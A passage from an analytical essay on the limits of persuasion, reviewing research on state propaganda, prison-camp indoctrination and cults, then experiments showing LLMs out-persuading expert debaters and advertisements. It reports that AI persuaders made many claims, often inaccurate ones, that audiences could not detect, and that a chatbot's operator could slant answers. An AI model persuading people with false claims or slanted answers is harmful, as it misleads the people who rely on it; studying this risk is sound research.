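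But people can learn from an LLM's mistakes only if they notice them. Someone who buys a bad detergent finds out when they wash their clothes. Suppose an LLM gets one answer in ten wrong, and a user notices one mistake in ten. After 200 answers, she has received 20 wrong ones but noticed only two, so she may conclude that it is wrong just 1% of the time. More experience would then make her trust the LLM more without making her better at judging its answers.

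People could also learn to distrust AI too much. If they ignored everything a chatbot told them, they would ignore even its accurate arguments against conspiracy theories.

One proposed shortcut is to label AI-written messages. Labels can work in advertising. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of disclosing sponsored content*, pooled 61 papers and found that telling people that content was sponsored made it less credible to them and lowered their opinion of the brand. But an AI label shows only how a message was produced, not that someone paid for it.

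An AI label may therefore make little difference. The chatbot that Chen and colleagues tested was about equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or a human. A label naming the organisation behind the chatbot would be more like a sponsorship label and might have more effect. Research on the sleeper effect suggests putting the label before the message, because distrust seems more likely to fade when people learn about the source afterwards.

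## What have propaganda states and high-control groups achieved?

Someone who doubts a chatbot can check its claims elsewhere or ask a friend, but some persuaders have been able to prevent that. A dictatorship can close rival newspapers and rewrite schoolbooks, and a prison camp or closed religious community can also control whom people talk to and when they sleep. Persuaders with this much control should come closest to the limit of what persuasion can achieve. The evidence about them is weaker than the evidence on advertising or canvassing, because nobody can randomly assign people to live in a dictatorship. Researchers rely instead on accidents that exposed some people to more propaganda than others, such as hills blocking a radio signal.

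### Hitler's speeches and Nazi radio

The Nazi party won less than 3% of the vote in 1928 and more than 37% in July 1932. Hitler made 455 public appearances between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his speaking in public, and March 1933. Total attendance was at least 4.5 million. Many people at the time thought his speeches explained the party's rise.

Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested this by matching areas within ten kilometres of a speech with similar areas further away and comparing how the vote changed in each. If the Nazi vote rose by 15 points in both, for example, the speech had added nothing.

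Most of the estimated effects were within one percentage point of zero. The estimate was negative between 1930 and July 1932, when the party gained the most votes. Hitler's early appearances lowered turnout in 1930 by 2.4 points, mostly at the expense of the Communists. Selb and Munzert connect the drop to the violence that accompanied Nazi events, so it may reflect intimidation rather than anything Hitler said.

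The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. The incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, limited the campaign to six days by decree and did not campaign himself. Hitler chartered a plane and made 21 appearances across the country. He lost, but according to IFLScience, the appearances gained him one or two percentage points in the places where he held rallies. The speeches may have had an effect because this was the most one-sided campaign in the study, but a single exception could also be due to chance.

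These results measure what a visit by Hitler added to the rest of the campaign. Local speakers, leaflets and marches also reached towns he never visited, so the party's propaganda as a whole could have had a much larger effect than his speeches. The Nazis also had no media monopoly before 1933. They had little access to radio, and most public media opposed them.

Radio provides a better test because control of it changed. In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) compared areas with better and worse access to radio. While the democratic government broadcast news that favoured its own side, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with better access. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the broadcasts. By the election on 5 March, radio was helping the Nazis instead. It later helped them recruit party members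 and led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

The same broadcasts increased denunciations most in places with a long history of anti-Semitism and reduced them in places where anti-Semitism had been rare. So even a government that controlled every station could not count on moving all its listeners in the direction it wanted.

### Growing up under Nazism

Children have fewer settled views than adults, and the Nazis controlled their schools and youth organisations as well as the media. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for lasting effects in surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked Germans seven questions about Jews. They defined committed anti-Semites as respondents who gave one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions, including whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

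About 3.6% of people born outside the 1930s met this definition. People born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet it, after adjusting for education and other differences. Older Germans are generally more anti-Semitic than younger ones, so a fairer comparison excludes everyone born from 1950 onwards, which reduces the gap to 3.9 points. On the average of all seven questions, the 1930s group scored 0.35 points (roughly 0.3 standard deviations) higher than everyone else, and 0.20 points higher than others born before 1950.

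The effect was larger in places where people were already prejudiced. Voigtländer and Voth measured this earlier prejudice by the vote between 1890 and 1912 for several parties that campaigned solely on an anti-Jewish programme. Their estimates imply that being born in the 1930s raised the chance of becoming a committed anti-Semite by about 4 percentage points in districts where these parties had won no votes, and by about 8 points where they had won a tenth of the vote.

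Voigtländer and Voth think schooling was probably the main cause, partly because the other explanations failed. The number of radios, cinema seats and party members in a town did not predict how much more anti-Semitic its 1930s generation became. But they couldn't compare places with more and less Nazi schooling, because it was the same everywhere. The youngest people in the group were six when the regime fell and had barely started school. Voigtländer and Voth reply that children can pick up prejudice before school age, but in that case parents and older children may have taught them as much as teachers did.

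People born in the 1920s, who spent more years in Nazi schools, scored higher than average on the seven questions, but only the women were more likely to be committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the Nazi party's own combat force, and died in large numbers. In support, they show that fewer men of this age survived in places with more anti-Semitic activity. The explanation is plausible, but they needed it only because the result did not match the prediction.

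About nine in ten people who spent part of their childhood under the Nazis were not committed anti-Semites when surveyed. But the surveys took place more than fifty years after the war, when people had heard the opposite message for decades and had good reason to hide anti-Semitic views, so the effect in 1945 may have been much larger. An effect of 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations after half a century is also unusually long-lasting. Most of the message effects in earlier sections shrank considerably within weeks.

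### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority led a genocide that killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi, described them as cockroaches and sometimes announced where particular people were hiding. Few Rwandans had a television or read a newspaper.

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the killing the station caused. Because Rwanda is very hilly, one village could receive the signal while a similar one nearby could not. He compared how many people in each village were later prosecuted for violence. A one-standard-deviation increase in radio coverage raised that number by 12–13%. Another station that did not incite genocide had no such effect, which suggests that the content mattered, not just access to radio.

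Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 of the 509,000 prosecuted perpetrators, or 10%, to RTLM. The share was much higher for organised militias, at about 22,000 of 77,000, or 29%. Most of these 22,000 were in villages near the ones that received the signal. He suggests that the broadcasts persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited people face to face. This resembles Katz and Lazarsfeld's two-step flow.

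Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that people who could receive the station did not necessarily listen to it. Similar studies in other countries used surveys or radio subscriptions to check that people with better reception listened more, but nobody has such data for Rwanda. In the median village, only a tenth of the area had reception. Danning also found that adding radio coverage to the statistical model did not improve its predictions of violence in villages left out of the analysis. He notes that most other research has struggled to connect the broadcasts to people's participation in the genocide.

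The first objection is weaker than it looks. If reception is just an imprecise measure of listening, the true effect of listening should usually be larger than the estimate. The objection is serious only if places with better reception also had something else that encouraged violence, such as better roads. Yanagizawa-Drott tried to adjust for such differences. The failure to improve predictions is a reason to be less confident in the 10% figure, but it doesn't rule out an effect, since something that caused a small part of the violence may hardly improve predictions.

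It is also unclear how much of the effect was persuasion. RTLM told its listeners that the government wouldn't punish them for killing Tutsi or taking their property, which was true. Someone who already wanted a neighbour's land could act on this without changing his opinion of the Tutsi. Militias could also use the announcements to find victims. Danning suggests that militia members may have travelled to villages with reception to look for people named on air, which would be another reason for the violence nearby.

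### Textbooks and censorship in China

The best evidence on present-day propaganda comes from China. Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2017) studied a new high school curriculum that the government introduced in different provinces in different years between 2004 and 2010. Which politics textbook students used therefore depended on their province and the year they started high school. The government had stated in advance which views it wanted students to hold.

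Cantoni's team surveyed students at Peking University and compared these groups. Those who had used the new textbooks viewed China's system of government more favourably, were more likely to consider it democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. The curriculum did not achieve all its aims, and the evidence that it changed behaviour was mixed. Students at one of China's best universities may differ from other young people, because they had to learn the textbooks unusually well to get in but may also be better at questioning them.

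The study compared two official curricula, so it doesn't show how much Chinese schooling as a whole affects political views. Both groups also grew up under the same party, with the same television news and censored internet.

Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) followed roughly 1,800 university students in Beijing for about 18 months and gave a randomly chosen group free access to a tool that unblocks censored foreign websites. Access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half of the students given access never used the tool, and hardly any of the rest used it to read blocked foreign news.

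Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news by paying them for correct answers to quizzes about it. These students kept reading after the payments stopped. They learned about events that the government censors, became more pessimistic about China's economy, and trusted its government less. Some were willing to pay for the tool themselves. But they passed on little of what they had learned, even to their roommates.

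So the students' trust in the government did depend on the absence of rival sources, but censorship only had to keep students from getting into the habit of reading those sources, not block them completely. Researchers had to pay the students to look at the other side before it could influence them, as they had with the Fox viewers who watched CNN for $15 an hour.

Rival sources don't always weaken a regime, though. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but hills and distance kept the signal from the area around Dresden. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller (2009) used this difference and found that people with access to Western television were more satisfied with the East German regime. They think this is because viewers mostly watched for entertainment, which made life under communism easier to bear.

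### Propaganda that nobody has to believe

Much state propaganda is so crude that it seems unlikely to convince anyone. *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), by the political scientist Lisa Wedeen, describes Syrian officials praising President Hafez al-Assad as the country's leading pharmacist, a claim that neither they nor their audience believed.

In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), the political scientist Haifeng Huang argues that only a government with a lot of money and a disciplined organisation can fill every classroom and television channel with its slogans. The propaganda is therefore evidence of strength, even to people who think the slogans are nonsense. Citizens who conclude that the government is strong will expect protests to fail, so they will stay at home.

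If propaganda only signals strength rather than persuading people, those who have absorbed more of it should think the government is more powerful without liking it more. Huang found this pattern in a survey of Chinese university students. Those who knew more of the official messages were not more satisfied with the government, but they thought it was better at keeping control and were less willing to take part in dissent. This was a correlation, so it may instead reflect that students who expect the government to last take more trouble to learn its slogans.

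Huang later tested the idea in experiments reported in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018). Crude propaganda made people think worse of the government but also made them less willing to protest. Measuring only one of these effects would give a misleading picture of whether the propaganda worked.

The textbooks Cantoni studied did change attitudes, so propaganda can presumably persuade people as well as intimidate them. Subtle material in a textbook may be more persuasive than a slogan on every wall, which mainly intimidates.

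East German elections show how far public behaviour can differ from private belief, as it did in Asch's experiment. In May 1989, East Germany reported that almost 99% of voters had supported the official list of candidates in local elections. Some of those votes were fraudulent, but many people did vote for the list, often in front of officials. In March 1990, after the Berlin Wall had fallen, the country held a free election, and the renamed ruling party won about 16%. Some voters had changed their minds in the meantime, but most of the apparent support probably never existed.

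### Prisoners of the Korean War

A prison camp gives the persuader far more control than a government has over its citizens. During the Korean War of 1950–53, Chinese officers tried to convert captured American soldiers to communism. When some of these prisoners made broadcasts for the enemy, many Americans concluded that the Chinese had a new method of controlling minds. The journalist Edward Hunter had popularised the name "brainwashing" for it in 1950.

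The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed returning prisoners for the US Army and described a less mysterious programme. The Chinese separated officers from their men and broke up groups of friends. They held back encouraging letters from home but delivered upsetting ones. Prisoners had to attend long lectures, discuss them in small groups and write confessions and self-criticisms. Those who cooperated got more food, medicine or freedom to move around, and informers made it risky to complain.

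In *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), Schein described the process in three stages. Captors first "unfreeze" a prisoner's views by cutting him off from everyone who supports them. They then offer new views, often through cellmates who have already accepted them, and finally reward him until the new views settle. Schein thought the prisoner's inability to leave mattered more than the content of the lectures.

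When the war ended, prisoners could choose whether to go home. About 3,600 Americans went home in the main exchange and 21 refused, though most of the 21 later returned to the United States. The refusers may also have had reasons other than communism, such as fear of prosecution for informing on other prisoners. Even if every refusal is counted as a conversion, the programme converted well under 1% of the men it had held, many of them for more than two years.

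Collaboration was much more common. Army researchers judged that about 15% of the prisoners had cooperated seriously with their captors. Dozens of captured airmen also signed false confessions that the United States had used biological weapons. They withdrew the confessions after their release, but American authorities had threatened to prosecute airmen who didn't, so neither the confessions nor the withdrawals are good evidence of what the men believed.

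Of roughly 21,000 Chinese prisoners held by the United Nations forces, about 14,700 refused to return to China, a rate more than a hundred times that of American prisoners in Chinese camps. But many of these men had fought for the Chinese Nationalists before the communists drafted them, and anti-communist prisoners controlled some of the compounds and beat men who wanted to go home. The refusals reflect earlier loyalties and violence as well as any change of mind, and nobody knows in what proportion.

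The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied a harsher version of the same methods for *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). He interviewed 25 Westerners whom China had imprisoned and 15 Chinese who had been through "thought reform", most of them at universities. Interrogators kept some of the Westerners in chains and deprived them of sleep, while their cellmates shouted at them to confess. Nearly all the Westerners confessed to something. Some came to half believe their confessions, and several were confused for months after their release, but only a small minority still held their captors' views when Lifton followed them up. He interviewed only people who had left China, so he would have missed anyone converted so thoroughly that they stayed.

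### Joining and leaving the Moonies

In the 1970s, thousands of young people in the United States and Europe left their jobs and studies to live in new religious communities. One of the best known was the Unification Church of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, whose followers the press called Moonies. Many parents believed the church had brainwashed their children, and some paid "deprogrammers" to abduct them and argue them out of their new faith.

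The sociologist Eileen Barker spent several years studying the church and published her results in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). New recruits usually attended a residential weekend of lectures, then a week-long course and then a longer one. Critics said that hardly anyone could resist these workshops. Barker checked by following about 1,000 people who attended one near London in 1979. In round numbers:

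| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attended the first weekend | 1,000 | – |
| Went on to the week-long course | 300 | 30% |
| Joined full time for more than a week | 100 | 33% |
| Still full-time members two years later | 50 | 50% |

About 90% of workshop attendees did not join, and about half of those who joined left within two years, generally without deprogramming. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found a similar rate in the United States, where about 9% of 104 workshop guests joined.

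These figures show that the workshops were not irresistible, but they don't show that the workshops were weak. The campaign advertisements in earlier sections moved voting intentions by around one percentage point, whereas one workshop guest in ten gave up an ordinary life for at least a short time, a far bigger decision than how to vote.

But the guests had agreed to spend a weekend with a religious group, and many were already looking for something of the kind, so they were not typical of the general public. There was also no control group of similar people whom the church turned away. If 50 of the 1,000 guests would have joined some such community anyway, the workshop persuaded 50 of the remaining 950, and the persuasion rate is about 5% instead of 10%. If, in addition, only one in 200 of the people whom members approached in the street agreed to attend, the same workshop's rate among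 everyone first approached is about 0.03%.

Barker also compared members with people who had attended a workshop but not joined, and with others of a similar age and background. The members did not seem unusually weak or suggestible. Guests who appeared most vulnerable tended either not to join or to leave soon after joining. She concluded that the workshops worked mainly on people whose hopes and experiences already matched what the church offered.

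### The brainwashing dispute

The question soon reached the courts, as former members sued religious groups and parents defended deprogramming. In 1983 the American Psychological Association (APA) set up a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control. Its chair, the psychologist Margaret Singer, had also studied returned prisoners from Korea and often testified against such groups. In its report, the task force argued that cults, along with some therapies and self-improvement courses, used these methods to harm people.

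In May 1987 an APA board rejected the report because it lacked "the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach necessary for APA imprimatur". The board also said that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue, so it did not decide whether Singer was right, though defenders of new religions have often cited the rejection as proof that brainwashing is a myth. In 1990 an American federal court refused to let her testify about brainwashing in a criminal case, on the grounds that scientists did not generally accept her theory.

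Critics of the idea of brainwashing cite Barker's figures and the prisoners who went home. They also argue that much of the evidence for it comes from former members whom deprogrammers had taught to describe their experience that way. When the sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left religious groups voluntarily, only 9% said their group had duped or brainwashed them. And if the only sign of brainwashing is that someone holds strange beliefs, it can't also explain those beliefs.

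Defenders of the concept, such as the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki, reply that low recruitment rates don't count against it, because brainwashing happens to committed members and its main effect is to make leaving very hard. A drug can be addictive even if most people who try it don't become addicts. Someone who has given the group her savings, lost touch with her family and learned to think of outsiders as evil may stay even when she is miserable. Defenders also point out that some groups deceived people into attending workshops. In California, the Unification Church's recruiters often hid which organisation they belonged to, and in 1988 the state's supreme court allowed two former members to sue the church for fraud.

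The two sides disagree less than it seems. Barker's evidence is strong against the claim that a few days of lectures can override someone's will, but it has little bearing on members who have spent ten years in an isolated community. Zablocki's account of those members is plausible, but most of the support for it comes from interviews with people who left. Testing it properly would require following members of more and less controlling groups from the start. If members stay mainly because they have nowhere else to go, their staying also falls outside O'Keefe's definition of persuasion, which requires some freedom to refuse.

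Jonestown, in Guyana, is often cited as the extreme case. In November 1978 more than 900 members of the Peoples Temple died there, most from cyanide, on the orders of their leader, Jim Jones. Some adults seem to have drunk the poison willingly, after years in which Jones had rehearsed mass suicide with them. But about 300 of the dead were children, armed guards surrounded the site, and some bodies reportedly had injection marks. Nobody knows how many of the adults believed in what they were doing, how many were afraid and how many had no choice.

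### Do these cases set an upper limit?

Most estimates of state propaganda's effect are too low to serve as an upper limit, because they compare people exposed to more propaganda with people exposed to somewhat less. A German town without radio still had Nazi newspapers, schools and police. If propaganda affects everyone in a country equally, comparing towns will show no effect.

The division of Germany allows a broader comparison. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found that, years after reunification, East Germans still wanted the state to do more for people than West Germans did. The paper estimated that the difference would take 20 to 40 years to disappear. But East Germans had both heard communism praised and lived under it for four decades. They were used to state jobs and childcare, and many lost work after 1990, so their preference for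 a larger state could come from experience rather than propaganda.

Figures for behaviour, by contrast, overestimate persuasion because they include the effect of threats and rewards. A message alone would have convinced fewer people than the 15% of prisoners who collaborated or the 99% of East Germans who supposedly backed the official list. Even some of the 21 Americans who refused to go home may have done so more from fear of a court martial than from admiration for Mao.

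The cases are therefore most informative about a persuader that has none of these powers. Mercier uses several of these cases to argue that mass persuasion usually fails, but the German and Chinese schools did change what some young people believed, and the change could last. These schools had years of access to children, few competing sources and the authority to set exams. An outsider who can only talk to people, and whom they can ignore, should not expect to match their results with the same methods. However, none of these regimes could give millions of people well-informed answers to their individual doubts, so we can't tell from their record how much such answers would add.

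## Which limits of human persuaders do machines lift?

A radio station broadcasts the same speech to every listener, and a canvasser can talk to only one voter at a time. An LLM can write a detailed reply to each of a million people at once. Researchers have directly tested whether this makes it more persuasive than skilled humans, at least in text conversations, and have partly tested whether it makes persuasion cheaper. Most claims about its other advantages, such as endless patience or the ability to pose as a crowd, are still supported by arguments rather than experiments.

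### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues) reports four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

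The researchers tried hard to find and motivate good human persuaders. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and let them choose the proposals. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best four persuaders in each of these groups won between £250 and £1,000. Compared with the control group, the effects were:

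| Persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, using the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to use facts and evidence | 13 to 14 |

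The AI's figure is 13.9 in the first two experiments and about a point lower when the third is included. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups.

The coaching let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their effect rose by only about one point, which could have been due to chance.

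These averages could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect separately. The estimates are rough because most people held fewer than 30 conversations. Only three of the 318 people had an estimated effect significantly above the AI's. If every human had been as persuasive as the AI, about 16 would have scored significantly higher by chance alone.

An earlier experiment found the same advantage in a different task. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 1,242 Americans either take an online quiz or try to persuade the quiz takers. The persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive humans earned a bonus worth twice their basic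 pay. Claude got more people to choose its answer than the humans did, whether that answer was right or wrong, even though wrong answers reduced the quiz takers' chances of a bonus.

### Slowing the AI down

The debaters took an average of 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To test whether this difference explained the AI's advantage, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

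This is the best evidence that a machine lifts a particular human limit. The slowed AI had the same knowledge as the fast one, yet it did no better than a well-prepared debater. But the test changed speed and length together, so we can't tell which matters more. The rules also held the humans back by barring them from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply, whereas a real campaign could give its staff prepared paragraphs.

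Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput helps because it leaves room for more factual claims. The fast AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were.

However, the researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random, and one comparison fits the explanation poorly. Coaching raised the debaters' average from about 3 claims to about 4.5, but the slowed AI still made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It is also unclear why extra claims work. Each may add a reason, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener. Length itself may also impress people, as dual-process models predict for inattentive readers.

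The claims don't seem to need to be true to persuade. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. If audiences can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, the accuracy of a persuasive AI depends mostly on the people who build and instruct it.

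### Donations and the conditions of the tests

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. They raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers' figure is imprecise, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so "three times as effective" is a rough estimate, but the gap of nearly 15 pence is far too large to be due to chance.

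Canvassers normally work face to face, but here they had to type. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that humans might do better in speech, though the experiments on video and good listening described earlier suggest the gain may be small. The persuaders were also strangers, and nobody has compared an AI with a friend or family doctor, who can draw on an existing relationship.

The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, and many took part in several. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) criticises the field for concentrating on public policy and on participants from the United States and Britain. So the evidence is strong for text conversations between strangers about policy, and much weaker for anything else.

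### What a persuaded voter costs

Human conversation is expensive. At the rate these canvassers earned, the deep canvassing described earlier would cost more than £1,100 in talking time for each new supporter of an immigration policy. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, the computing for one chatbot conversation cost about five cents.

That study found chatbots about as persuasive as videos made by people. Besides the teacher's video, it tested real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, the minimum wage and transgender people's access to toilets. The chatbot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, won over about as many people as the advertisements did, though the advertisements did slightly better on the full five-point scale.

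Chen and colleagues then tried three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot, and compared the costs with a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip:

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through advertisements on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
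| Chatbot, through a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

A "persuaded voter" here means one additional person who favours a policy about a month later, not an additional vote. Nearly all of the chatbot's cost goes on finding people to talk to, so automating the conversation saves only an expense that was already small by comparison.

The chatbot's apparent advantage depends on Chen and colleagues' assumption that advertisements keep only 1% of their survey effect in ordinary life, the lowest guess of any expert they asked, while chatbots keep all of it. At the experts' median guess of 14%, persuading a voter with advertisements would cost about $7, far less than with the chatbot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may overstate the chatbot's effect. Their transcripts suggest that people who arrived through Meta were less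 willing to engage, or harder to persuade, than the paid participants.

Newer chatbots are more persuasive than advertisements in the same kind of survey. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on 12,988 Americans. The chatbots raised support for lower college fees for immigrants by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. On the minimum wage, the effects were 13.6 points for the chatbots and 5.9 for the advertisement. The second comparison is weaker because the advertisement failed to display in the new survey, so the researchers took its effect from the 2025 study and adjusted it for differences between the two samples.

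Better models may explain only part of the improvement. The chatbots in the new study wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, compared with 281 in the last experiment of the earlier one, and they had different instructions. Given what happened when Hackenburg's team slowed the AI down, the extra text could explain much of the gain. The chatbots also held people's attention for longer than the advertisement did, since reading 614 words takes more than two minutes.

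If the lasting effect grew by about half, in proportion to the immediate effect, persuading a voter would cost roughly $30 to $50, still several times the $7 estimate for advertisements.

### Do facts make a chatbot more persuasive?

The researchers instructed the AI that beat the debaters to rely on facts and evidence because of an earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 LLMs on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. LLMs told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved attitudes by 8.3 points, while those told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Instructions based on deep canvassing did worse than the simple instruction to persuade. This may partly explain why the chatbots in the 2025 cost study, whose instructions drew heavily on deep canvassing, only matched the advertisements.

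Chen, Kalla and Le used exactly the same information prompt and found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude and Grok a little, but it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. In a second experiment with newer models, GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0. The researchers also rated the transcripts and found that attitude change was strongly associated with urging people to act, for example by phoning their representative, but not with citing sources and numbers. But a chatbot may suggest a phone call only once the other person already seems to agree, so the transcripts can't show whether the urging changed attitudes.

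The two teams tested different models and different questions. Americans have argued about immigration and the minimum wage for years, so another statistic may add little, whereas many of the 707 British issues were probably less familiar. This explanation is a guess, and it doesn't account for the differences between the models. A campaign may find that instructions that work on one model fail on another.

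### Tailoring and testing messages

An LLM could also write a different message for each person, based on data about them. People have worried about this since the consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed to have targeted voters in 2016. Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation in their 2025 study by giving models people's initial opinions and their reasons for them. In some versions they added nine further details, such as age and party. The average effect was 8.5 points without personalisation and 0.43 points higher with it. No version added more than one point.

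*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* calls the evidence on personalisation conflicting, because another study found that AI messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. A chatbot may gain less from such profiles because it already responds to what the person types. We should also expect small gains from personalisation if different people react similarly to the same arguments, as Coppock's experiments suggest they do.

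Selecting replies by their predicted effect has produced larger gains, at least with some models. Campaign professionals are poor at predicting which message will work, and finding out by experiment takes thousands of participants. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 versions of its reply and sent the one predicted to persuade most.

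This raised the effect of two open-source models by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3. It made the smaller one at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, from a baseline of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models' 12 replies may have been too similar. For machines and human campaigns alike, choosing the best of several messages helps only if the messages differ in quality.

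Combining the best model, instructions, personal data and selection method gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average version. About 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The inaccuracy looks like a side effect of pushing models to make more claims. When the researchers told one model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

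### Advantages that rest mostly on argument

Chatbots never get tired, but this may do little to improve any single conversation. The humans in the comparison with experts often held several conversations in a row and showed no sign of fatigue. Tirelessness probably matters mainly because it makes labour cheap.

A chatbot could also build a relationship with someone over months. Chen and colleagues (2025) think it very likely that chatbots will become more persuasive as users come to trust them, but expect such long use to be costly for a campaign. Their experiments tested only single conversations. The effects of repeated conversations might add up, or later conversations might only repeat arguments the person has already considered.

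Maynard's hypothesis that people lower their guard because an AI has no visible motive is also untested. The comparison with experts is little help in testing it, because participants weren't told that their partner was an AI. Many may have guessed when 300 words appeared at once, and participants rated the AI as more human when it was slowed. Labelling messages as AI-written seems to make little difference to how persuasive they are, so people may be responding more to the content than to the supposed source.

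Many AI accounts could imitate a crowd, and the writing would cost very little. Suppose 1,000 accounts each post ten 50-word comments a day, for a total of 500,000 words. Writing that much at the debaters' pace of about 34 words a minute would take about 30 people working full time. Generating it with a chatbot would cost about $100 a day at the price Chen and colleagues paid, roughly five cents for 260 words.

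The operator would still need accounts that pass the platform's checks and people who see the posts. Chen and colleagues suggest that flooding social media might be cheaper than holding conversations, but they didn't test this. Research on conformity suggests that a fake crowd might do more to make an opinion look respectable than to convince anyone of it.

Control over a source that people already consult may be the most important of these advantages, because the persuader doesn't have to win their attention. Someone who asks a chatbot about a new tax has chosen to read the answer. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, some to ask about politics. Whoever runs a popular chatbot could slant its answers by leaving things out, as partisan television channels do.

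Chen, Kalla and Le warn that malicious actors could exploit this dependence if they gained control of such systems. Users could check the answers elsewhere, but most of the Chinese students given free access to uncensored news didn't look at it. The experiments in this section tested chatbots that argued a case on request, so they don't show how a slightly biased assistant would affect its users over several years.

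### Limits that remain

Getting people's attention is as hard for a machine as for anyone else. When Chen and colleagues offered people on Meta $1 to chat, 8,253 users saw the advertisement and 73 of them (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If those conversations worked as well as the ones in the comparison with experts, they would move average opinion among everyone who saw the advertisement by only about 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. YouTube could show an advertisement to an estimated 42 million people in a month, whereas the paid survey panel had about 110,000 active American users.

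Existing attitudes are less of an obstacle than one might expect once a conversation has started. In the comparison with experts, nearly half of the people who opposed a proposal changed sides after talking to the AI. But the debaters had picked the proposals they expected to argue most persuasively, and nobody was asked to abandon a party. Chatbots have also persuaded voters in experiments on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Chen, Kalla and Le point out that the researchers could compare those effects only with the effects of advertisements in earlier studies, which had different participants and settings. Attitudes may matter most when people are deciding whether to start a conversation.

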